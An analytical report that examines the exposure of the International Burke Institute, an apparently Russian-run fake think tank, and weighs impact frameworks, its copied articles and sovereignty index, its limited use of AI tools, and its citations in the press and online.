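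Category Six is the exception because it includes actual consequences. Under the 2020 wording, an operation qualified if it included a call for violence, so a post calling for violence could in principle get the highest rating even if nobody saw it. The 2022 version excludes generic threats and requires the operators to show both the intent and the apparent ability to cause harm.

The scale also rates an operation at a single point in time. This is partly deliberate, because investigators need a provisional rating to decide which of two operations to look into first and cannot wait for complete data. The weakness is that an operation that is exposed and then drops out of the news may keep its first rating indefinitely, although OpenAI did revisit Stop News when its operators came back. Brandt's article repeated the August rating before Šlerka's evidence appeared.

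A harder problem in rating IBI is that the scale gives no weight to assets that few people have used yet. During the October hack, as CRC points out, anyone who followed a link to IBI from another website, a republished article or an AI summary found the underwear parody instead of research. The operators lost their main asset and then recovered it, but the rating would have been the same throughout. Nimmo's answer is that researchers should document persistent operations even when they appear to be failing. Investigators had identified Secondary Infektion's unusual features while it was still in Category Two, which later helped them recognise its work in the Corbyn leak. This is good advice, but it concerns what researchers should do in addition to rating an operation. OpenAI did much the same when it put its remarks about IBI's infrastructure in a separate paragraph after the rating.

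*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, takes the criticism further by arguing that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral and works less well for those that don't need wide exposure. It quotes the AI company Anthropic, which called for new frameworks in 2025 after finding a service that ran fake personas for paying clients. The paper proposes accounting for people's individual conversations with AI, how well an operation has integrated into communities, and the information contained in AI models.

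This criticism is partly unfair to the scale, since Categories Four and Five can each depend on a single journalist or politician, and neither requires anything to go viral. But the paper identifies a gap in how the scale rates an operation like IBI. An official who copies a sovereignty score into a confidential briefing might matter more than thousands of readers who scroll past it, yet the scale would not count the official unless the briefing had visible consequences.

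OpenAI may also have a conflict of interest, because it rated IBI on a scale devised by Nimmo, who joined the company in 2024 to investigate influence operations. The report on IBI names only OpenAI as its author, so it is unclear whether Nimmo had any part in the rating. The 2020 Brookings paper that introduced the scale disclosed that Nimmo had received access to Facebook data for wider research, and that Google, Facebook and Twitter gave Brookings general funding.

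OpenAI's ratings do not show a simple bias toward low scores, which a company reporting on misuse of its own product might prefer because they suggest that it caught the operators early. OpenAI put both No Bell and Trolling Stone in Category Four. Nimmo also published the criteria years before joining the company, and anyone can reapply them. In practice, however, outsiders cannot check the "indications of breakout" without knowing what they were.

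### Two alternatives

EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compares the Breakout Scale with five other frameworks, including the group's own Impact-Risk Index. Of the six, only the Breakout Scale and the Impact-Risk Index have specific indicators, scores and thresholds. The Impact-Risk Index covers views, shares and reactions, languages, formats, the media that carried a claim and the people who spread it, but not the number of communities. Its latest version also includes AI-made personas, large-scale translation and automatic replies as factors that can increase impact.

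On the Impact-Risk Index, IBI's posts would score low on views but higher on platforms, languages and formats. The synthetic personas on Instagram would add to the score even though hardly anyone followed them. The operators' methods would therefore count for more than they do on the Breakout Scale. However, the index does not fit the institute well, because EU DisinfoLab designed it for individual hoaxes. An analyst could score one video by a fake journalist, but it is much less clear what they would score in a ranking of nearly 200 countries, where no single number is a hoax that a fact-checker could disprove.

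The ABCDE framework, from a 2020 Carnegie Endowment report on EU policy, sorts a case under the headings actor, behaviour, content, degree and effect. "Degree" covers spread across platforms, coverage in the media and use of several languages. "Effect" covers harm, such as polarisation or damage to institutions. For IBI, an analyst could fill in "degree" with the platforms, the Telegram channels and the press citations, but would have to leave "effect" almost empty. The framework produces no number for comparing IBI with Stop News or No Bell, but it makes clear which evidence is missing, which a single category can obscure.

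Assessing "effect" would take a different kind of research. EU DisinfoLab distinguishes the "potential impact" suggested by views and shares from "effective impact", which means real changes in attitudes or behaviour. It notes that establishing such changes often requires studies with human participants. None of the indicators in its comparison covers assets that operators hold in reserve, such as a working website or an index that journalists can look up. Replacing the Breakout Scale with one of these frameworks would therefore not test OpenAI's claim that IBI's infrastructure mattered more than its audience.

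## What was built, and what AI contributed

OpenAI's claim that the institute mattered more than its audience depends on what the operators built. They borrowed much of it, copying articles from real scholars, listing experts who had never heard of IBI and naming partners that deny working with it. None of this requires AI. The documented uses of AI are mostly in promotion, where the operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts and unnamed tools to produce faces and videos for invented people on Instagram. The index and the country reports are the hardest parts to judge because IBI has not shown who wrote them or how.

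### The experts and partners

IBI's website lists hundreds of experts. In July 2026 the list included the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Neither has commented, so their listing is little evidence either way of a real connection to IBI. Radim Polčák, a vice-rector of Masaryk University in Brno, did not know he was listed until Šlerka asked him about it, and replied "I have nothing to do with them". Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor of international affairs at George Washington University who was also listed, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no association with IBI and found the situation "really disturbing". The three CFR experts had not heard of the institute.

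These denials come from a handful of the hundreds of people listed, and journalists chose whom to call. Some of the others may have agreed to appear. But Quiroz-Gutierrez also found that the list included experts who had died before IBI existed, such as the Israeli political scientist Shlomo Avineri and the Chinese legal scholar Jiang Ping. They could not have agreed, so at least part of the list is false.

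The list also matters for the index, which IBI claims was the work of more than 100 experts from 50 countries. It is unclear whether these are the same people who appear on the website. If they are, some of the judgments used to produce the scores may not have come from any expert. IBI could settle this by naming the people who rated each country.

All five claimed partners denied the connection. They were easier to check than the experts because each has a press office. It is easy to add a false partner to a website, and the claim works as long as readers don't check with the organization named, such as UNICEF.

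### The copied articles

OpenAI reviewed 36 articles that the website linked to its experts and found that 34 (94%) were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Some of the copies carried the wrong author's name, though OpenAI did not say how many. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article describes all 34 as misattributed, which OpenAI did not claim.

The difference matters because IBI defends itself as an open-access library that gives full credit to its sources. Aaronson's case partly fits that description. The site offered a download of an article that Aaronson really had written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. A library might do the same, but it would not normally present the author as one of its own experts.

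OpenAI's two main examples do not fit it at all. In July 2025, Cambridge University Press published an article by Yunas Samad, an emeritus professor at Bradford University, on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, a programme of Chinese-backed infrastructure projects in Pakistan. IBI's copy named a different author, a University of Nottingham professor who specialises in South Asian politics.

The Migration Policy Institute, an American think tank, published the other article in April 2025. Meghan Benton, Natalia Banulescu-Bogdan and Kate Hooper wrote it. IBI dated its copy 21 January 2026 and credited it to Kate Howell, supposedly an expert at the Migration Policy Institute. The real Kate Howell is a food scientist in Australia, and the portrait on IBI's page matches one on a 2017 conference page about Howell.

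OpenAI suggests that the operators wanted authentic content to make the site look legitimate, while hiding where it came from. This explains the Samad article well, since a specialist in South Asian politics is a believable author for it. It explains the migration article less well, because a food chemist is not a believable author for work on migration. The names are similar enough that a person or a program may have looked up Kate Howell instead of Kate Hooper, and IBI changed the name to Hooper's after OpenAI's report. The copying would still be dishonest if this was carelessness, but some of the false names would be accidental.

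The 94% figure may not hold for the whole site, because OpenAI did not explain how it chose the 36 articles or how many articles the site contained. If it drew them at random from a much larger collection, the true share of copies would probably be between about 81% and 99% (95% confidence interval). If it picked articles that already looked suspicious, the share on the whole site could be much lower. The sample covers only articles linked to experts, so the figure does not apply to the country reports. The two remaining articles may be original, or OpenAI may not have found their sources.

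Some of the site's material seems to have been drafted in a Slavic language. An article about Germany refers to "the Svetofor coalition", meaning the coalition of social democrats, liberals and greens that Germans call the *Ampelkoalition*, or traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. An English or German writer would be unlikely to use the word, but a translation program might leave it untranslated as if it were a name. Because the ChatGPT accounts also contained Russian prompts, a Russian draft is the most likely explanation.

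### The Burke Sovereignty Index

The index's seven fields are political, economic, technological, informational, cultural, cognitive and military sovereignty. *The Sovereignty Gap*, a paper presenting the index, was posted on the American Political Science Association's preprint site in May 2026. It lists the same seven fields and says the scores combine public international data with "structured expert assessment".

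Some of these are easier to measure than others. A researcher can look up a country's military spending or its share of imported energy, but technical sovereignty is vaguer. Foreign Policy Blogs' *When Small Countries Take Technical Sovereignty into Their Own Hands* (2026), which treats the index as genuine, defines it as a country's capacity to control its digital infrastructure, data, cybersecurity and technological decisions without depending too much on outsiders. Scoring a country on this definition requires deciding how much dependence is too much, and readers of the ranking cannot see who decided that or on what grounds.

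Šlerka found that IBI publishes a list of indicators, the data sources and a description of how it combines statistics with expert ratings. On its methodology page, IBI does not include the experts' answers or explain in detail how individual figures become scores, so an outsider could collect the same data and still be unable to reproduce the ranking.

The missing step can change who comes out ahead. Suppose an index has only two parts, military and cultural. Country A scores 90 and 50, and country B scores 60 and 76. If both parts count equally, A wins:

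- Country A: (90 + 50) / 2 = 70
- Country B: (60 + 76) / 2 = 68

If culture counts twice as much as the military, B wins:

- Country A: (90 + 2 × 50) / 3 = 63.3
- Country B: (60 + 2 × 76) / 3 = 70.7

With seven parts and an unknown number of expert ratings, the makers have far more room to adjust the result. The makers of many respectable indices face similar choices, but they can publish the weights and let critics try others.

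*The Sovereignty Gap* makes surprisingly modest claims for the scores. Its abstract calls them "heuristic estimates" rather than "cardinally measured quantities". Differences between cardinal quantities are meaningful, as with weight, where the gap between 10 and 20 kilograms equals the gap between 20 and 30. The abstract also describes the pilot scores as illustrative and says that nobody outside has replicated them. By that account, the difference between fourth and tenth place may mean very little. IBI's own reports nevertheless use a country's rank as the starting point for an accusation, without similar caveats.

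OpenAI describes the index as a way to praise Russia and denigrate Western countries, and The Jerusalem Post repeated this. But the index ranks the United States first, so Ynetnews is wrong to list the US among the countries with lower scores.

Russia's fourth place is still flattering, because it puts Russia ahead of every member of the European Union. But a large nuclear power with its own oil and gas would do well on many honest measures of autonomy, so the result does not prove manipulation. Russia's rank probably owes more to how the index defines sovereignty than to any altered number. An index that counts dependence on allies as a weakness will favour Russia over most of Europe, even if every figure in it is correct. OpenAI's description fits how IBI used the ranking better than it fits the ranking itself.

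### The country reports

The country reports abandon the index's neutral tone. Some cover a single country, especially critics of Russia's war such as France and Germany, and others compare two. The report on France claims that Emmanuel Macron opened the country "like a safe with historical capital" and is selling it off in parts. The report on Germany calls for military independence from American bases and for politicians who put the German people before "corporate boards of directors in New York". A comparison of Slovakia and Italy calls both countries "Hostage-Countries" of the EU.

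The index is useful to the operators even though the reports contain little measurement. On a site with a country ranking and a list of professors, an anonymous essay against Macron looks like the findings of a research programme rather than one more opinion on the internet. The format also gives the operators plenty of material, since 200 countries can form 19,900 different pairs.

### Which parts involved AI

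The table lists what investigators have established about the making of each part. "None shown" means only that nobody has published evidence of AI.

| Part | How the operators made it | Use of AI | Who established this |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of experts | Used names of real people, some of them dead; several had no link to IBI | None shown | Brandt; Šlerka; Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Partners | Named well-known organisations that deny any link | None shown | The Insider |
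| Articles | Copied 34 of 36 in a sample; apparently machine-translated some others | Not OpenAI's models; translation software likely for some | OpenAI |
| Index | Combined statistics with expert ratings, according to IBI | Unknown | Šlerka |
| Country reports | Unknown | Not OpenAI's models; other tools possible | OpenAI |
| Social media posts and replies | Asked ChatGPT for them in Russian | Yes | OpenAI |
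| Logos of a dozen Telegram channels | Asked ChatGPT for them | Yes | OpenAI |
| Invented people on Instagram | Generated profile photos, videos and supporting material | Yes, tools not named | Meta |
| Website code | Unknown | Yes, according to the hackers | CRC, reporting the hackers' claim |

Meta's evidence is the main reason to think AI did more than write copy for the operation. Meta uses this network as its example of "full-stack synthetic personas", invented people whose photos, videos and background material all come from AI. It lists the background material as "bios, research articles, and/or graphics". The "and/or" leaves open whether every persona had all three, and Meta did not say how many research articles it found or how it recognised them as AI-generated.

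This seems to contradict OpenAI, which says that its models did not generate the articles on IBI's site. But the two companies may be describing different texts, because Meta also found papers by fictitious authors on academic hosting platforms. They may also be describing different tools, since OpenAI can speak only for its own. OpenAI did not explain how it ruled out its models, so it is unclear whether it searched all its records or only those of the accounts it banned.

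### Whether the institute was "AI-built"

The phrase "AI-built" is wrong on the published evidence, at least for the institute as a whole. Brandt's article, unlike the summary above it, describes AI as a tool for promoting infrastructure that already existed. Ynetnews reported that the operators used ChatGPT to draft both articles and comments, although OpenAI had specifically excluded the site's articles.

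Without the AI use that investigators have documented, IBI would have lacked its Instagram personas, its fluent English posts, some logos and perhaps some research papers. The personas and posts had little audience. IBI would still have had the website, the list of experts, the false partners, the copied articles, the index and, as far as anyone knows, the country reports. These are the parts that made it look like an institute.

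The Hanover Institute for Public Policy fits the phrase better. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that an American advertising firm runs it with Israeli funding, and that it published more than 100 AI-written articles in less than a month. IBI's operators used other people's articles, which were cheaper and better suited to their purpose. A Cambridge University Press article has an argument and references that hold up when a specialist reads it, unlike most machine-written filler.

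For now, "AI-promoted" is the more accurate description. Other AI tools may have written the index's explanatory text or the polemics about France, and evidence that they did would change this judgment. AI may also have written the website's code, though the only evidence so far is the hackers' "vibe coded" remark.

### Scale, language and attribution

Brandt argues that AI helps operations like this one by letting them produce targeted content at scale, removing the language mistakes that used to give them away, and making it harder to work out who is responsible. The evidence from IBI is different for each claim.

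The evidence that AI helped IBI operate at scale is weak. OpenAI described the ChatGPT output as "isolated promotional posts", and Meta removed only 24 accounts and Pages. IBI's operators could have automated their comments, as the Israeli influence-for-hire network did, but investigators have not reported this.

Brandt's point about language is better supported. The operators told ChatGPT to remove signs of Russian, and the mistakes that OpenAI published come from elsewhere, such as "Svetofor" in an article that OpenAI's models did not write. Similarly, ChatGPT made the American Observer channel's picture, but OpenAI did not say that ChatGPT wrote the profile, which contains the phrase about "hazzy". So the clumsy English remained mainly where the operators apparently had not asked ChatGPT for help. This comparison is small and accidental, but it suggests that the operators would have looked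 more convincing if they had used AI more.

Generated faces have a similar advantage. OpenAI could match the portrait on the false Kate Howell page to an older picture because the operators had used a real person's image. Investigators cannot trace a newly generated face this way because it has no original. Meta's investigators could still recognise most AI videos by forensic analysis, but ordinary Instagram users do not check accounts this way before following them.

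The operators' use of AI gave Substack readers fewer clues that a post's writer was Russian. It also gave OpenAI more evidence for attribution than it would otherwise have had, because the company could see the incriminating instruction to hide those clues.

OpenAI concluded that the accounts very likely originated in Russia, but did not say who employed the users. According to Ynetnews, Der Spiegel found online evidence linking IBI to Dor Moriah, a charity run by Israelis with Russian and Ukrainian backgrounds and with alleged ties to the Russian Foreign Ministry. Neither IBI nor the charity answered Der Spiegel's questions. Investigators trace such links by following people and documents, so ChatGPT's ability to imitate a native speaker makes little difference to that work.

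Brandt's conclusion that AI is "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing," foreign operations is therefore reasonable if it refers to the field in general. IBI is only moderate evidence that AI is accelerating them. Nobody has measured how long the operators would have needed to write the posts themselves, and the time they saved went into posts that few people saw. The leaked budget reported by ipress.ua also includes monthly spending on content and opinion leaders, so the planners did not expect software to do everything.

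### Fake authorities before generative AI

OpenAI sees the case as an example of how operators can use AI within a larger effort to "manufacture authority", hide the source of the views they favour and create assets that they can expand later. OpenAI is right to describe AI as part of a larger effort, because operators were manufacturing authority long before they had AI.

In Operation Denver, the KGB and its allies spread the false story that the US had created the AIDS virus. An Indian newspaper printed an early version in 1983 as an anonymous letter, supposedly from a well-known American scientist. Jakob Segal, a real biophysicist in East Germany, later gave the story a scholarly form. The Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University has studied a recent Russia-linked campaign that combines the KGB's Operation Denver methods with social media, digital publishing and AI. The newer technology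 changed how the operators distributed their stories more than it changed their reliance on credible people to tell them.

Indian Chronicles, cited earlier as an example on the Breakout Scale, is an even closer match to IBI. When EU DisinfoLab exposed it in 2020, the operation had been running for about 15 years, mostly before usable text generators existed. Its operators revived defunct organisations and think tanks under their old names. They also used a dead expert's name, as IBI later did. Louis Sohn, an eminent scholar of international law, died in 2006, but the operation kept using his name for events in 2007 and 2011.

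Invented writers were also getting published before synthetic video was available to support them. American alternative media ran articles by "Alice Donovan", a supposed freelance journalist, in 2016 and 2017, even though the persona had no talking video on Instagram. US prosecutors later identified the name as a false identity used by Russian military intelligence.

These precedents show that fake institutes were possible without AI, but AI may still make them cheaper and therefore more common. Several recent cases would fit this explanation. Meta found a fictitious research institute in Moldova that ran opinion polls with leading questions, and the operators then advertised the results as reliable statistics. The Nigerian newspaper Vanguard reports that fake think tank websites amplified the articles from the No Bell operation. *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov,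 2026) describes invented "expert centers" as a newer Kremlin tactic in Israel, where Russian operators had earlier copied the news site Walla.

A list of recent cases cannot show that such operations have become more common without a count of earlier cases, and investigators now look harder for them than they did in 2005. The Moldovan polls also have more in common with the Burke index than with any use of AI, since in both cases the operators wanted numbers that other people could quote.

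### How well the institute can grow, and who can stop it

OpenAI also argues that the operators could scale up their assets later, which is plausible for the index. Once they have scores for almost every country, they can respond to an election or a summit with a new report in an afternoon and use a language model to translate it into as many languages as they like. Unlike the operators of a network of fake local news sites, they don't need a new brand for each target.

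Relying on one brand also makes the operation vulnerable. Doppelgänger's operators constantly replace their fake news sites, so losing one does little harm. An institute has to keep its name because its value lies in the citations and search results that have accumulated under it. Since August, anyone who searches for IBI can find OpenAI's report beside its website. It is too early to say how much this will deter people from citing IBI, but the site came back after the October hack, which shows that exposure did not make the operators give up.

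The institute was exposed because its operators used ChatGPT. OpenAI began with AI-generated posts and followed them to the website. Much of the evidence against the institute had been public for months. Anyone could have compared the copied articles with the originals, and any listed expert could have found their name with a search engine. Yet in January 2026, Foreign Policy Blogs described the index as an ordinary source. If the operators had written their own posts, the institute might have lasted much longer, so using AI was not worth the risk for them. However, OpenAI's reports have a selection effect, because OpenAI finds operations that use its products and would miss a fake institute that avoided them.

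Meta maintains that AI has not defeated its main detection method, which looks at how accounts behave rather than what they post. Accounts that share equipment or act in coordination remain suspicious even when their English is perfect. IBI is an awkward example of this, because information from OpenAI led Meta to the network.

This kind of detection has a more basic limit. It can identify the accounts that promote an institute, but the institute's most valuable helpers are real people with nothing to hide. For example, a lecturer who finds the Burke Sovereignty Index through a search engine and cites it in a footnote is behaving as lecturers normally do.

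## Where the institute's work was published and cited

IBI's work appeared in an American Jewish newspaper, on a foreign policy blog and on an academic preprint site. The audience figures from OpenAI and Meta do not include those readers. Šlerka reported that media and academic texts had picked up the institute's work, which is the main evidence that the institute achieved more than its social media accounts did. However, at least two articles about the index were by a writer who had identified as an IBI expert, and it is unclear how independent the others were. IBI could evidently get its work published elsewhere, but that does not show that outsiders had come to trust it.

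### An opinion piece in the Jewish Exponent

The Jewish Exponent, a Philadelphia newspaper, ran an opinion piece by Avraham, *Behind the Rhetoric of Sovereignty*, that promoted the index before IBI had released it. Avraham wrote as "an expert of the International Burke Institute" and said its teams had worked for a year on measuring how independent states really are. IBI was to present the full list of UN member states "this December", which must mean December 2025, because the institute only registered as a nonprofit in July 2025 and the article was online by March 2026.

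Avraham argues that states are equal in law but very unequal in practice. A government can control its borders and still depend on foreign capital, or have an army but no control over its digital space. The argument is respectable, and plenty of scholars with no link to Russia have made similar ones. The piece contains no scores and does not single out any country. It comes closest to the storyline Meta described in a passage about governments quietly negotiating away their sovereignty through trade agreements, debt and digital platforms.

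Avraham disclosed the connection to IBI in the second paragraph, but the author's note at the end lists only a job at the news site JerusalemOnline. The piece appeared months before OpenAI published its findings, and nothing in it suggests that Avraham knew of any Russian involvement.

According to the article, several people on IBI's list of experts had never heard of the institute, but Avraham publicly claimed to work with it and described helping governments with risk assessments and "institutional diagnostics". If officials did take advice from IBI, that would be more serious uptake than a newspaper column, but Avraham did not name the governments, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

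The photograph came through JNS, a news agency that supplies Jewish newspapers. If the article did too, other papers may also have printed it. In a count, five newspapers running the same agency article would look like five separate decisions to trust IBI, even though most of the editors may have trusted only the agency.

### Country comparisons on Foreign Policy Blogs

Foreign Policy Blogs, which is separate from the magazine Foreign Policy, used the index at least three times in the first half of 2026 or shortly before. Its January article on technical sovereignty treated IBI as an ordinary source. The other two articles applied the index to pairs of countries, a format IBI also used in its own reports.

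Foreign Policy Blogs published Avraham's *Greece vs. England*. Greece gave up control of its currency when it joined the euro, and then had to accept its creditors' terms during the debt crisis. The United Kingdom left the EU to regain control, and lost trade as a result. Avraham concludes that both countries are only partly sovereign.

The article hardly relies on the index to reach that conclusion. It mentions "Burke" more than a dozen times, as in "Burke terms" and "the Burke framework", but gives only one score, about 77 out of 100 for Britain's political sovereignty, and none for Greece. The rest of the evidence consists of ordinary economic and political figures, such as the 26% fall in Greek GDP between 2008 and 2014 and the 61.31% of Greek voters who rejected the creditors' conditions. The biography below the article does not mention IBI, though it may predate Avraham's work there.

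In the other comparison, Foreign Policy Blogs relies much more on the scores. Portugal gets about 472.4 points out of 700 and Argentina about 428.7, a gap of 43.7 points. The maximum of 700 suggests that IBI adds up seven scores of up to 100 and gives each field the same weight. If so, the undisclosed judgments are mostly about how IBI combines statistics and expert ratings into a single score for each field.

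The article gives both countries' scores for three of the seven fields:

| Field | Portugal | Argentina | Portugal's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 71.6 | 49.8 | 21.8 |
| Cultural | 83.1 | 86.7 | −3.6 |
| Military | 45.4 | 52.4 | −7.0 |
| These three together | 200.1 | 188.9 | 11.2 |
| All seven | 472.4 | 428.7 | 43.7 |

The three fields account for only 11.2 points of the gap. The other 32.5 points, about three-quarters of it, come from political, technological, informational and cognitive sovereignty, for which the article gives no scores. The article still says the whole gap reflects "not geography or culture, but strategy". Two total scores cannot show why they differ, and the article evidently repeats the numbers without the caveats in *The Sovereignty Gap*, the preprint presenting the index.

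Argentina spends only 0.47% of its GDP on defence but has a higher military score than Portugal, a NATO member, largely because Argentina has no significant foreign military presence. In this case, the index's definitions favour a country outside Western alliances.

The article concludes that Portugal comes out ahead because it gave powers to the EU and gained stability in return. IBI's own reports argue nearly the opposite about Europe. Readers persuaded by the comparison might think better of European integration, so a citation of the index can spread IBI's name while undermining its message. The operators may have been happy with that, since each harmless use makes the index look more established. But not every article that uses the index is a success for Russian propaganda.

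### Academic platforms and imitation magazines

The operators could also put IBI's material in places that resemble independent publications without having to persuade an editor. This is a form of information laundering, which means passing material through apparently independent outlets to hide its origin.

Meta found papers by fictitious authors on academic hosting platforms. Many such platforms let researchers share work before peer review, and the checks on new papers can be light. That openness is useful to honest researchers, but a paper's presence on a platform is weak evidence of its quality. A reader who finds one of these papers through a search engine may see its title, abstract and references and take it for ordinary scholarship.

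Fabricated papers can also inflate a citation count. If the operators uploaded five papers, each citing the index and the other four, the index would gain five citations and the papers would gain 20 from each other, even if no outsider had read them. There is no evidence that IBI's operators did this on purpose, but anyone counting the index's academic citations would need to rule it out.

*The Sovereignty Gap* presents the index itself, so it isn't an independent citation. Being on a preprint site doesn't make it one of the papers by invented authors. It would be evidence of uptake if scholars with no connection to IBI began citing it.

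Most of the IBI "studies" that OpenAI sampled were copies. A student who cites IBI as the publisher of a copied article on its website has been misled about the source, but the argument may come from a good scholar. Such a citation lends IBI some credibility without spreading propaganda, unlike an essay that uses the index to argue that France has lost its independence.

Šlerka found IBI's content on sites imitating Forbes and Rolling Stone. These pages are not uptake, because no editor at either magazine chose to publish the content. They could still add to the operation's reach, since the content may have reached readers who mistook the sites for the real magazines. If a real newspaper quoted the fake Forbes, that would be uptake, and the newspaper's readers would have no reason to connect the claim with IBI.

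VSquare's *Journalist Admits to Receiving Cash to Promote Fake Russian Think Tank* (2026) reports that accounts promoting IBI on TikTok, YouTube and X featured interviews with "western opinion leaders" that also appeared on the better-known fake news sites of the Doppelgänger campaign.

### People who represented or promoted IBI

Real people in Israel gave the institute a legal existence and someone to send to meetings, which ChatGPT could not provide. It is much less clear how many of them knew about the operators in Russia.

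VSquare and its partners used registration documents to identify the founder as Igor Kaminnyk, an Israeli born in Odesa. The institute's registered name is "The Burke International Institute", which explains the reversed word order in IBI's August statement that had looked like a mistake. They also reported that the founder lobbied members of the Israeli parliament, and that the founders had close ties to a man suspected in an Estonian criminal case of spying for Russia. These ties are a reason to investigate further, but they do not establish what either founder knew about the ChatGPT accounts.

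Israelinfo's *OpenAI вскрыла фальшивый «израильский институт», созданный в России*, a Russian-language report published in Israel, relays Le Monde's finding that IBI's website listed a bank account for donations that was also used by Dor Moriah, the charity that Der Spiegel linked to the institute. Several people who publicly promoted IBI's work had also attended Dor Moriah's events.

The bank account is stronger evidence than attendance at events. IBI could name UNICEF as a partner without asking, but it would have little reason to send its own donors' money to an unrelated charity. Dor Moriah supports Russian-speaking immigrants, and many people might go to the events for that reason alone. Some caution is also needed with Israelinfo, because its report that Fukuyama and Chomsky had denied working with IBI conflicts with Šlerka's later account.

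The Insider reports that IBI's leaders had links to political activists, rabbis and members of parliament, and to other organisations promoting pro-Russian narratives. It adds that taking part in these organisations' events does not in itself mean that someone knew of a connection to a disinformation campaign. A politician may accept an invitation after checking little more than the date and the topic, and IBI's website, legal registration and impressive list of names could reassure anyone who checked further.

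OpenAI also left open how the people who may have represented IBI at conferences were connected to the operators. Ynetnews goes further, arguing that the evidence does not conclusively prove that Moscow created and controlled the whole organisation. Even if Meta is right that the operators created IBI, some people who later joined or promoted it could have believed it was genuine.

OpenAI's reference to conferences could mean either speaking at them or only attending, so a list of events would help more than another general warning. An IBI representative who gave a talk to 40 officials would have reached a small but useful audience. One who only attended and took a photograph for the institute's website would have reached nobody, although the photograph might later make IBI look well connected.

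### The retracted admission of payment

Some of IBI's press coverage was probably not independent. The journalist who admitted taking cash, then tried to retract the admission, had been spreading the institute's material across Israeli media outlets, according to VSquare.

The first statement deserves some weight despite the retraction, because admitting to such a payment can damage a journalist's career. The payment does not show that the journalist knew of any Russian involvement, since a person can take money from someone they believe to be an ordinary client. But articles written in return for the money cannot count as evidence that journalists found IBI convincing.

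The admission also concerns only one person, so it would be unfair to apply it to everyone who wrote about the index. The Jerusalem Post quotes IBI's claim that it "brings together researchers, experts, journalists, and authors". Some of them may have contributed for free because they were interested in the subject or wanted another affiliation. Unpaid contributors are still not independent users of the index, but they did nothing improper by writing about it openly.

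### What the citations show

The table sorts the known uses by how they came about. It includes only uses that investigators have described or that anyone can read, so it gives examples rather than a count of the uptake Šlerka reported. A dash means the date is unclear.

| Use of IBI's work | Date | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| Avraham in the Jewish Exponent | Late 2025 | Written by a self-described IBI expert |
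| Foreign Policy Blogs on technical sovereignty | January 2026 | Cited the index; author's independence unclear |
| Foreign Policy Blogs on Greece and the UK | By June 2026 | Applied the index; same author as the Jewish Exponent piece |
| Foreign Policy Blogs on Portugal and Argentina | By June 2026 | Applied the index; author's independence unclear |
| *The Sovereignty Gap* on a preprint site | May 2026 | Presented the index itself |
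| Papers Meta found on academic platforms | – | Published under invented names |
| Pages Šlerka found on imitation magazine sites | – | Republished IBI's content |
| Items in Israeli media traced by VSquare | – | Spread by an expert who admitted being paid, then tried to retract |

Two of the eight rows might show an outsider finding the index and deciding to rely on it, but none clearly does. Three of the four articles with a known outlet also appeared on the same blog network, so the list is less varied than it looks. Šlerka's wording implies that better examples exist, particularly in academic texts. One good example in a respected journal would matter more than several further blog posts.

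IBI argued in August that a third party's citation does not prove cooperation with the institute, but it doesn't prove independence either. The same author's piece in the Jewish Exponent gives reason to doubt that the *Greece vs. England* article reflects outside interest in the index. Assessing a citation therefore requires checking what else the author has written and whether IBI lists them as an expert.

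The number of readers is unknown for every row. A newspaper's circulation would only give an upper limit, because most subscribers do not read every opinion piece. A blog may have very few visitors on a given day. There is also no evidence of what readers believed afterwards.

Even so, I would not dismiss these articles because of their probably small audiences.

A social media post loses most of its audience within days, but an article stays online and can turn up whenever someone searches for a country's sovereignty score. Another writer may then cite the article without visiting IBI's website. The articles could therefore be more useful to the operators than a similar number of posts, if people find and reuse them.

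### What a proper count would need

A researcher would have to search for more than the institute's usual name. The legal name is slightly different, some writers refer only to "the Burke Index" or "the Burke framework", and Israelinfo reports that some materials used the name "International Anti-Corruption Institute". The search would also need to cover news archives and scholarly databases in Hebrew, Russian, French and German.

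Most of the work would come after the search. Suppose it produced 60 results, and the researcher sorted them like this:

- 20 reports about the exposure of IBI
- 15 pages on IBI's own site, imitation magazines or other connected sites
- 10 duplicate copies of agency articles
- 8 articles by people with ties to IBI
- 7 apparently independent uses

The numbers are invented to illustrate how 60 mentions could shrink to seven. The first group would be a particular problem after August 2026, because every article warning about the institute also mentions it. An automatic count would therefore make IBI's influence appear to grow just as its reputation collapsed.

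For the seven that remained, the researcher would ask the authors how they came across the index and the publishers how many people opened each article. It would also help to know whether each author used a score as evidence or mentioned the institute in passing. Two people should sort the results separately, since whether an author is independent or connected is often a matter of judgment.

Even a complete list of citations would not show whether the operation was good at getting them without a comparison to new rankings from small but genuine think tanks. Those rankings also get a few citations in their first year, partly because writers like having a number to quote. IBI's seven independent citations would be unremarkable if such rankings typically got ten, but surprisingly high if they typically got one. Nobody appears to have made this comparison.

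### Corrections after the exposure

It is unclear whether the Jewish Exponent or Foreign Policy Blogs has corrected or withdrawn any of these articles since August 2026. The versions online in the first half of the year included no warning about IBI, but OpenAI had not yet published its findings, so the editors had little reason to add one.

Adding a note at the top of each article would probably be better than deleting the article. Readers would learn about OpenAI's and Meta's findings, and investigators could still see how the author had used the index. For *Greece vs. England*, the note could also mention the author's connection to IBI. Most of that article's figures do not come from the institute, so the editors might be able to remove the institute's figures and keep the argument.

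Scholars who mentioned the index only in a footnote can remove the reference with little effect, but a paper that used the scores in its calculations would need new data and perhaps a new conclusion. Corrections also tend to stop at the article that cited the index directly. If a student took Portugal's score from Foreign Policy Blogs and cited only the blog, a search for IBI's name would miss the student's essay, and the student might never learn that the number came from a fake institute.

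## What leaked Russian planning documents show

In December 2024, two months before IBI's web address was registered, somebody in Russia's propaganda apparatus wrote a plan for a think tank in Israel that Western media would quote. The plan is among papers leaked from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm. If it describes IBI, the institute's tiny social media following is weak evidence of whether it was succeeding, because the planners wanted media citations. But nobody has shown that SDA runs IBI, and the same papers give good reason to distrust Russian contractors' accounts of their own success.

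### SDA and the leaks

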